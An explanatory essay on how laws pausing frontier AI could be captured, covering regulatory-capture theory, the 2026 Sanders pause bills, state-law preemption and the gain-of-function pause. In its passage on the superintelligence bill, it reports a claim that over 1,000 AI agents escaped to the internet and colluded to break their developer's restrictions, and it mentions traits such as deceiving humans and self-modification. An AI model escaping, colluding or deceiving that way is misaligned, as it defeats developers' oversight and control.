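# How a national law pausing frontier AI could be captured by firms, parties or the military

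## What a pause law contains and what it means to capture one

A pause law is a statute that stops some or all development of frontier AI for a set time or until some condition holds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its day. Bills before the US Congress in 2026 would impose such a pause. A company cannot withdraw a statute as it can its own promise to slow down, but it can try to influence the statute's wording. Capture occurs when a firm, party or arm of the state uses its influence to turn a law or agency away from its public purpose and towards that group's own interest.

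Public debate often confuses a pause with other legal instruments. A permanent ban lasts until the legislature repeals it. Under licensing, an agency decides applicant by applicant who may carry out the activity. "Pacing" slows development without halting it, for instance through compulsory tests or a waiting period between generations of models.

These laws differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A pause with a fixed term expires. A ban continues, and so does a pause that ends only when some body makes a finding. Under licensing, an applicant stays shut out if officials don't act on its application, while its licensed rivals keep working. A law called a pause works as a licensing scheme if officials hand out permissions freely, and as a ban if nobody could ever meet the condition for ending it.

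AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults in late September, found that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 8% said "too slowly" and a quarter said "about the right pace". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% from a February survey. Neither figure measures support for a law that stops AI development, and people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting one. Many also lack confidence in the politicians who would write such a law. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job of handling AI.

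### The seven pieces of a pause statute

Whoever drafts a pause has to settle seven matters, and somebody stands to gain from each.

1. **Whom the law binds.** The text might cover developers of models, owners of data centres, or every company above a certain size. A lab gains from a definition that catches its rivals and misses its own corporate structure.
2. **What activity it stops.** Training a new model, releasing it, using it inside the company and researching better training methods are all separate activities. A lab with a strong unreleased model gains if the law forbids training but allows release.
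3. **Where the threshold lies.** Many proposals use a compute threshold, a line drawn at an amount of training computation and counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A lab whose methods need less computation than its competitors' gains from a line drawn just above its own work.
4. **Exemptions and grandfather clauses.** An exemption is a class of actors or uses that the statute itself leaves outside the rule, and a grandfather clause lets products or facilities existing on a given date escape it. The armed forces gain from an exemption for national security, and incumbents (firms already established in the market) gain from a clause that protects the models they already sell.
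5. **Waivers.** A waiver is an official's permission, case by case, to do what the rule forbids. A firm on good terms with the government gains from a loose standard, and so does a ruling party that can trade permissions for support.
6. **The administering body.** This could be a civilian department, an independent commission or a defence agency. Whoever appoints its heads, supplies its experts or later hires its staff gains influence over every decision it makes.
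7. **The lifting condition.** This is the event or finding that ends the pause, together with the body that decides whether it has occurred. A lab with the best model on sale gains from a condition that is slow to arrive, and a party in office gains from one whose timing it controls.

A threshold can fail even if nobody manipulates it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models from smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Several thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the initial run, would also have missed those models even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company and everything it develops instead of the individual model. This avoids the problem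 of setting a threshold for models, but makes the definition of whom the law binds more important.

Grandfather clauses have long been used in other industries. When the US government began licensing interstate trucking in the 1930s, carriers already on the road could apply under such a clause. By 1944, the government had received 89,511 grandfather applications and 21,324 new ones, according to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Over the following decades, the freight carried by licensed trucking firms grew immensely, while the number of firms fell.

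### Why industries want regulation and why voters let them have it

Stigler used trucking as one example of a broader claim, that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His argument starts from the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to get cash subsidies, keep out new rivals, weaken substitute products or fix prices.

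A cash subsidy attracts new firms to the industry, which shrinks each firm's share. Control over entry avoids this problem. Stigler's example was the quota system that limited oil imports into the United States. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. Refiners still preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

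A democracy puts up with this partly because each person loses little. Spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, $5 billion comes to about $25 a head, and few people will study oil policy, let alone organise against it, to save $25. A refiner, however, may gain more from the policy than from anything else the government does. Voters also choose representatives only every few years and on all issues at once, so they cannot vote on oil quotas separately. Political parties need votes and resources, and a concentrated industry can supply both. Stigler's view of dominant parties also bears on a pause. He expected a dominant party that rivals could not easily displace to solicit requests for protective laws and demand more in return.

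Stigler's evidence was uneven. In the early 1930s, railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 if they served only one and so did not compete with trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened railways less) and where roads were better. Those factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. A similar analysis of occupational licensing gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

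A pause on frontier AI is a very pure form of control over entry, since no newcomer may lawfully reach the frontier while it lasts. Unlike a trucking licence, it also restricts the incumbents. If the pause has no gaps, nobody can overtake the products the leading labs sell today, but the labs cannot build successors to them either. Exemptions, waivers and grandfather clauses could tip that balance in the labs' favour. This would harm, among others, the founders of companies that do not exist yet, who have no lobbyists.

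Stigler's account leaves out the people who want a rule for its own sake, whom the economist Bruce Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 Yandle had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew plenty. More surprisingly, some industry representatives feared that the council would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

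Yandle's explanation took its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because closed bars send customers their way. The bootleggers can rely on the Baptists to make the public case. Regulators are content too, because a uniform closing rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed most often when they address a real and widespread public concern and the "solution" also moves money towards a particular group.

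Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they profited when legal sellers closed. In a campaign for an AI pause, the Baptists would be people who fear catastrophe or mass unemployment, and the bootleggers would be any firms that profit from the law's wording. Those profits don't necessarily make the campaigners insincere or the law bad, just as alcohol can do harm whether or not bootleggers profit from Sunday closing. They also don't show that the firms wrote the law, since the firms may only have supported it.

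### The evidence needed before calling a law captured

The difference between profiting from a law and causing it is the main concern of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), a collection of studies by economists, lawyers and political scientists. Carpenter and Moss think observers diagnose capture far too readily, often from a good story and a correlation. They compare this to a murder inquiry, where a bitter argument between father and son a few days before the father's death makes the son a reasonable suspect but isn't enough by itself to convict him.

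Carpenter and Moss discuss the limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because of inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking, or public support. They are equally cautious about a favourite piece of historical evidence. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal railway regulator, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. The letter records a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome and is not evidence of what the commission later did.

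*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's closing chapter by Moss and Carpenter, discusses the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. A re-examination of the record found essentially no evidence of improper influence, although later scholars had taken the decision as a favour to existing stations. It also found that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Frontier AI is plainly a technically complex field, and another study in the volume showed that in such fields a regulator who honestly pursues the public interest may still appear to favour industry, because industry holds the information.

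Three questions follow from this work, and a law counts as captured only if the evidence supports an answer to all of them.

1. What was the public purpose of the law?
2. How did the law, as written or as applied, depart from that purpose?
3. Did the beneficiary cause the departure?

The law's purpose has to come from its text and history, since people disagree about what AI regulation is for. A provision can benefit somebody without departing from that purpose. For example, a waiver for research on making models safer might help one lab and still serve the purpose of the pause. The hardest part is showing that the beneficiary caused the departure, which takes evidence such as drafts, meeting records, donations, appointments or testimony, and some effort to rule out innocent explanations. If a law fails its purpose and the beneficiary had no hand in that, the law is badly drafted rather than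 captured. Most writing on capture is about industry, but the same questions apply to a ruling party or a defence department.

Even a finding of capture does not settle whether a law should go. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the law still does more good than harm, and strong if it no longer does. They put this in a simple inequality. Let $B$ be the benefits of a regulation, $K$ its costs, $C$ the loss due to capture, and $\eta$ the smallest net benefit that would justify having the law. The regulation was worth having if $B - K \geq \eta$, and capture is strong when

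$$B - K - C < \eta.$$

Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs 40 and $\eta$ is zero. The law is still worth keeping if capture causes a loss of 30, but not if it causes a loss of 70. The authors suspect that strong capture is rare. A pause might be more exposed to it than most regulation, though. A clean-air rule that exempts one factory still cleans most of the air. If the purpose of a pause is to prevent a single dangerous system, exempting the one lab able to build it could remove most of the benefit while everyone else still bears the costs.

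Moss and Carpenter also distinguish two directions of capture. In the kind Stigler described, incumbents use rules as a barrier to entry. In the other, firms press to weaken or abolish rules that bind them. Moss and Carpenter call this corrosive capture and think it is now probably the more common kind. Corrosive capture of a pause law would mean a high threshold, easy waivers and an early end.

### What researchers know about AI companies' influence

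In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), an early study of AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, most of the specialists interviewed also feared corrosive capture. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, some of them in Britain and the EU. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

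| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions get discussed) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, events) | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status (deference to technical experts and famous executives) | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

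These counts reflect which channels informed outsiders thought important, not how far any channel changed a law. Most of the interviewees did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none, but several of their examples concern elements that a pause law would also contain. One expert described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and to stretch its exemption for open-source models. Two others independently mentioned a former French official who had co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

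Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy against competitors. One expert doubted that labs were seeking barriers to entry, because they had yet to sell their products successfully. That reason dates from early 2024 and no longer applies once a lab has large revenues to protect. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That may be true for a small start-up, but a rich company one year behind the leader could pay for the run and still be held back by a pause. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

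In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, most often narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or contentious reading of existing laws. The articles cover only what journalists chose to report, so the counts are a poor guide to how often each tactic is used or succeeds.

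Public comments on proposed rules seem to be a weaker channel for capture than expected. US agencies must invite these comments, and some scholars suspect that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study did not examine whether agencies listened to some commenters more than others, or cover private meetings, which Wei's interviewees considered far more important.

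Scholars and commentators still disagree about whether AI companies would use a pause against their rivals. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, and expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Ball, who is also wary of a central AI regulator, answers that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Large firms have more often made clever use of existing rules.

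Ball's observation is a good reason not to assume a plot, but it matters less once a pause bill is advancing for other reasons. A lab that would never have asked for a pause still has strong reason to care about the date in the grandfather clause, and Ball credits the industry with skill at adapting to rules it did not seek.

Ball also thinks the usual list of groups that might benefit from a pause is too short. It should extend beyond the labs to doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, whose income AI threatens and which together include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give each of them one place to press for slower development or less useful products, for example through a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. These groups could want a pause to last well after the danger that justified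 it had passed.

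## The pause bills before the US Congress in 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, is the lead sponsor of two bills that would impose an AI pause. He introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, as its House sponsor. It would stop companies from building the data centers where they train and run models. In September he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would stop work on the most capable models. Sanders intends both bills to restrain the large AI companies, but parts of each would help some of those companies against others, and the superintelligence bill would give considerable power to whoever is president.

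### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced this bill on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) and published its full text on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI". Licensing would replace the pause once a new federal department is ready.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The sponsors seem to have tightened the wording before they published the bill. *Sanders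 superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only matches it would no longer qualify.

The difference could decide whether a product already on sale is legal. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. That description came close to matching a banned product under the wording of 3 September. The later wording is also hard to apply, because no accepted test shows when a system beats people at "most" tasks. The new department would have to choose a test, and its choice could make one lab's best model illegal while a slightly weaker rival stays on the market.

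Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the forbidden traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection has some force, since a 3 September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that had reached the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. If the ban covers such traits in today's models, every leading lab may be in breach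 on the first day, leaving officials to choose which to prosecute. Stan gives a milder account, in which self-modification is a warning sign for the department to watch.

The pause applies to systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations and would start immediately. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023. Such a low threshold makes one kind of capture harder, because none of today's leading labs can escape the pause by falling below it. It also stops smaller companies well behind the frontier, which was Ball's complaint about fixed thresholds.

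The sponsors' summary describes a pause on developing advanced AI but does not mention sales. Labs could presumably keep selling their existing models, unless the ban on superintelligence covers those models, while nobody could build a better one. A grandfather clause would have the same effect.

The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions depend on appointments and rule-making rather than on whether AI has become safer, and the president controls much of both processes. A president could prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving thin rules. The Senate confirms the heads of departments, so a majority there could also prolong the pause by refusing to vote on a nominee. "Fully staffed" is also a strange test, since large federal departments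 nearly always have vacancies.

Once the pause ends, the department would issue charters, and no company could develop or sell advanced AI without one. According to Roll Call, firms would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. This is the control over entry that Stigler thought industries value most, although the leading labs would need permission too. A board of AI experts would give the department what the sponsors call independent advice. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, so the board's independence would depend heavily on the rules for choosing its members.

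The sponsors propose punishing violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, describes the latter as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties would deter a reckless lab, but they would also give the government great leverage over any lab it chose to threaten, including in disputes that have little to do with safety.

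### Whether "no person or entity" includes the government

According to the sponsors' summary of 3 September, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. In American law, "person or entity" may not include the federal government, and so may not include the armed forces, although most readers would take the ban to cover everyone.

The Supreme Court explained why in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The Postal Service wanted to challenge a patent owned by a company called Return Mail, using a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency is not a "person" for this purpose. It relied on a long-standing presumption that the word excludes the government unless the statute's text or context shows otherwise. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes, supports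 this reading because its definition of "person" includes individuals, companies and partnerships but does not mention governments.

The words "or entity" strengthen the case that the ban would bind federal agencies. "Person" already includes companies by default, so "entity" should add something, and in ordinary English an agency is an entity. But the rest of the summary weakens this argument. Sanders and Casar would imprison "persons" and dissolve "entities", which suggests that they had human beings and companies in mind, since the Department of Defense has no corporate charter to cancel. Their second definition of superintelligence also names the US government as something the law should protect.

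In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), however, the Supreme Court applied a wiretapping law addressed to "no person" to federal agents, because exempting them would have defeated the law's purpose of protecting private messages. A court could use the same reasoning to apply a pause law to the government, since the law would be meant to stop anyone from building a machine that humans cannot control.

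The summary's wording alone does not make clear whether "person" includes federal agencies, though the penalties suggest it does not. Congress could settle this with one line defining "person" to include every department and agency of the United States. Neither the sponsors' summary nor Roll Call's report mentions such a definition or any exemption for the military.

If the presumption did apply, the government could legally build what it forbids everyone else to build. Private labs would still count as "persons" when they worked for the Pentagon, so the gap would matter most if the government hired researchers directly or took over a lab. The armed forces would be exempt without anyone having had to defend the exemption in a debate.

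### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would instead stop the growth of the computing power behind AI models, while leaving training, research and the sale of models alone. From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed". When announcing the bill, the sponsors said the halt would give the government time to write strong federal safeguards, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

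A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if its maximum power exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or server racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each.

Under Sanders's bill, existing data centres could keep running and labs could keep training new models in them, but owners could not upgrade the centres. The bill does not define "upgrading" either, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably be illegal. The bill does not exempt half-built sites, so construction there would have to stop.

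The bill would therefore treat finished data centres differently from unfinished ones. Anyone who owned a finished centre when the law took effect would have a scarce asset, and competitors could not build more. Their position would be much like that of the oil refiners in Stigler's example, who profited from import quotas. Labs that own their computing power would be safer than labs that rent it, because rents would probably rise. The bill's findings list the fortunes of Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies already own many large data centres. Those companies would gain an advantage over rivals that had yet to build, but they would also lose their own expansion plans, so the bill would not clearly enrich them.

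The Sanders moratorium contains no federal or military exemption and no power to grant waivers. It bans an activity without addressing the ban to any "person", so the presumption in *Return Mail* that "person" excludes the government does not apply, and a large military data centre falls within the bill's definition as written. Government lawyers could still cite *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), in which the Supreme Court said that general wording in a statute does not take away the government's existing rights unless the statute says so expressly. Even so, the government would find it harder to escape the data centre bill than one that covers only "persons".

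The data centre bill's enforcement looks weaker than the superintelligence bill's, as it sets no fines or prison terms for unlawful construction. The secretary of energy would publish quarterly reports on each centre's energy use, finances and working conditions, and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. One official, appointed by the president, would therefore have considerable say over which companies get permits after the moratorium.

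The freeze has no end date and would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to provide for federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses due to AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. Data centres built after the freeze could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take government subsidies. They would also have to get local consent and create union jobs.

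Several of those conditions have little to do with dangerous AI, and each has its own supporters. Construction unions, for example, would lose work during the moratorium but gain from the terms for ending it. Such a wide coalition may help pass the bill, but it would also give many groups a reason to prolong the freeze until their own condition was met.

A later Congress could legally repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. Repeal would need both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A party that wanted to keep the moratorium would need to control only the House, the Senate or the presidency. By contrast, the superintelligence bill lets the executive end its pause without another vote in Congress.

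The bill would also require the secretary of commerce to ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, both approve AI products before release and share AI companies' wealth with the public, so the ban would cover most of the world. The sponsors could use the ban to press other countries to pass similar laws, but foreign chip makers might see a chance to sell to the countries it cuts off.

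### Who gains from each kind of pause

An invented example shows how much depends on the form of a pause. Labs A, B and C have models that score 100, 90 and 60 on some measure of ability, and they improve by 5, 6 and 10 points a month. Lab A is ahead, but C is improving twice as fast. After $t$ months without a pause, C has caught up with A when

$$60 + 10t = 100 + 5t,$$

which gives $t = 8$. From then on C is in front.

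If Congress then stops all training for 12 months, no one's score changes during the pause, and C still needs 8 months to catch A after training resumes. A therefore leads for 20 months instead of 8.

If Congress instead forbids only models that score above 100, A has to stop while the others keep going. B takes under 2 months to gain the 10 points it needs, and C takes 4 months to gain the 40 it needs. When the ceiling lifts, the three labs are tied at 100, and C immediately pulls ahead.

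| Rule | Scores after 4 months (A, B, C) | Scores after 12 months (A, B, C) | C passes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 120, 114, 100 | 160, 162, 180 | after 8 months |
| All training stops for 12 months | 100, 90, 60 | 100, 90, 60 | after 20 months |
| Ceiling at 100 for 12 months | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | after 12 months |

Lab A would therefore prefer a complete stop to a ceiling, and Lab B would prefer the ceiling. The ceiling lets Lab C catch up in half the time, but Lab C would have taken the lead sooner with no pause.

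The superintelligence bill resembles the complete stop if all three labs train above $10^{25}$ operations. The findings of the data centre bill quote a call for a ceiling, the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 executives and researchers asked labs to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so other labs could have used those months to catch up. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a competing lab, xAI, in the same year. That gives him a motive, but as Carpenter and Moss would insist, it does not show that the motive produced the letter. Many people with nothing to gain also signed it.

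A freeze on new data centres could favour either the leader or its pursuers. Suppose C trails A by 40 points, and A improves by 5 points a month and C by 10. If new centres account for 1 of A's 5 points and 6 of C's 10, a freeze leaves both improving by 4 points a month, and C never catches up. If new centres instead account for 4 of A's 5 points, and C's progress comes entirely from better methods, A slows to 1 point a month and C catches up in about four and a half months. Predicting which lab the moratorium would favour requires knowing where each lab's progress comes from, and the labs know this much better than Congress does.

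Real labs do not improve at a steady rate, and no single score captures what they can do. If a law stops training but allows research, the lab with the most researchers may end the year with the most new ideas to try. Lab A may also keep its lead without profiting from it, because it cannot release anything better during the stop and customers may move to cheaper rivals.

The sponsors rarely discuss which labs would gain or lose from a pause, and speak of the large AI companies as one group with one interest. In a statement that Stan quotes, Sanders objected to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". His office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to keep the promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments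 based on companies' own tolerance for risk. On this view, a binding stop treats the labs equally, and any advantage it gives the leading lab is a side effect of preventing a catastrophe.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who made clear that he was not speaking for the company. Their support does not show that any lab wants the bill for commercial reasons.

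The example also illustrates the objection about foreign competition if we add a lab abroad that stands at 70 and gains 5 points a month. That lab would never catch A in an open race, but it would draw level after 6 months of an American pause. President Trump has described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders replies that the United States and China should negotiate limits, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The superintelligence bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but its domestic pause could take effect before any were reached. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to pausing first.

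Some campaigners for AI safety also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Axios reports that other critics regard talk of apocalypse as advertising for AI companies and would rather politicians deal with the harm people suffer now.

### Federal rules in exchange for a freeze on state laws

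While Sanders was proposing to pause AI, other members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating it through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Section 43201(c) of the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law of 2025, said that "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) points out that this would have stopped states from enforcing any AI rules, not only those that conflicted with federal law, and that Congress offered no federal rules in their place.

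On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the section by 99 votes to 1, after the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn forced a vote. In December 2025, Trump pursued the same goal without Congress by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The technology industry welcomed the order.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from making laws about how companies build AI systems, but states could still regulate how people use those systems.

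In return, the draft puts federal duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained the most powerful models and take in more than $500 million a year. Each would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Licensed independent auditors would check compliance every six months, with full access to the company's records, staff and systems. Before releasing a model, the company would have to publish the risks it had assessed, the results and the steps it had taken. Each violation could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

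These duties are serious but much weaker than a pause. A lab that followed its own plan and published its tests could train and release any model it liked. The revenue threshold also exempts a lab with billions of dollars from investors but few customers, however dangerous its work.

The freeze on state laws would work against anyone who wants a pause. If Congress did nothing, a state such as California could try to halt the training of frontier models within its borders. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would remove that option for three years, and with it much of the pressure on the labs to accept stronger federal law. A lab that feared a state pause might be willing to accept the audits in exchange for the freeze.

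The draft's audit and transparency duties expire after three years, together with its freeze on the broadest state powers, unless Congress renews them. The labs therefore could not keep the freeze permanently while their own duties lapsed. During those three years, however, the freeze would be more reliable than the duties. A company could cite the freeze in court as soon as the bill became law. Audits would work only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department office in charge of oversight, had the money, staff and political support to insist on them. The draft gives the Center $300 million over three years, but an administration friendly to the labs could neglect the audits and still defend the freeze.

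Such a bargain might be the result of capture, or it might be an honest compromise that gives the country one set of rules. The industry welcomed the December 2025 order, which shows what many companies wanted. The draft would give them part of that, but this does not show that they caused the draft's wording. Trahan's role in the draft also counts against a simple story of industry control, since she went against Democratic leaders who were preparing their own AI agenda.

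### Campaign money and the next Congress

The best-known campaign funds have focused more on general AI regulation and federal preemption of state laws than on a pause. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports one national AI law in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger federal ones.

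These sums show that leading labs, or people who run them, were paying for opposite sides of the argument about state laws. They do not show who is paying for or against the Sanders bills. Both funds received their first money before Sanders introduced either bill, so neither began as a response to them. If Congress took up a pause, the labs might divide again, this time over what form it should take.

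The AI industry spent money on the November 2026 midterms but did not get the result it wanted. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring AI safety had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so it is hard to credit either side's spending with the outcome.

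Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. Neither Sanders bill had got far by the election. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the data centre bill only as introduced, more than four months after Sanders filed it. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti thought the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass. All bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

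The new majority makes hearings and votes easier to get, but Democrats disagree about how far to go, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump resisted calls for greater oversight in September and could veto a pause. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline of legislation that would slow frontier development without a general pause, so Democrats have a milder option that a leading lab supports.

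A bargain that preempts state AI laws may have better prospects than either Sanders bill, because the president has already tried to obtain preemption. In exchange, Democrats could demand stricter limits on frontier labs, perhaps even a short pause. They would then have to decide whether states regain their powers if the administration grants waivers freely or ends the pause early.

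## The US pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Congress has never passed a pause on AI, but the US government has paused other dangerous research. From October 2014 to December 2017, it withheld new funding from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The agencies that funded the research could make exceptions for urgent work.

### Why the government stopped the money

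"Gain of function" covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Biologists make such changes routinely, and most raise no safety concerns. The dispute is about a small group of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters want to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, so that vaccines and treatments are ready sooner. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that a terrorist could copy the published method.

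The dispute became public in late 2011, when two research groups tried to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, first advised the journals to remove details that could help an attacker. In March 2012 the board changed its mind and backed publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

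In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended this voluntary pause. After a year the same 39 researchers and one more declared it over, so the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when to resume them.

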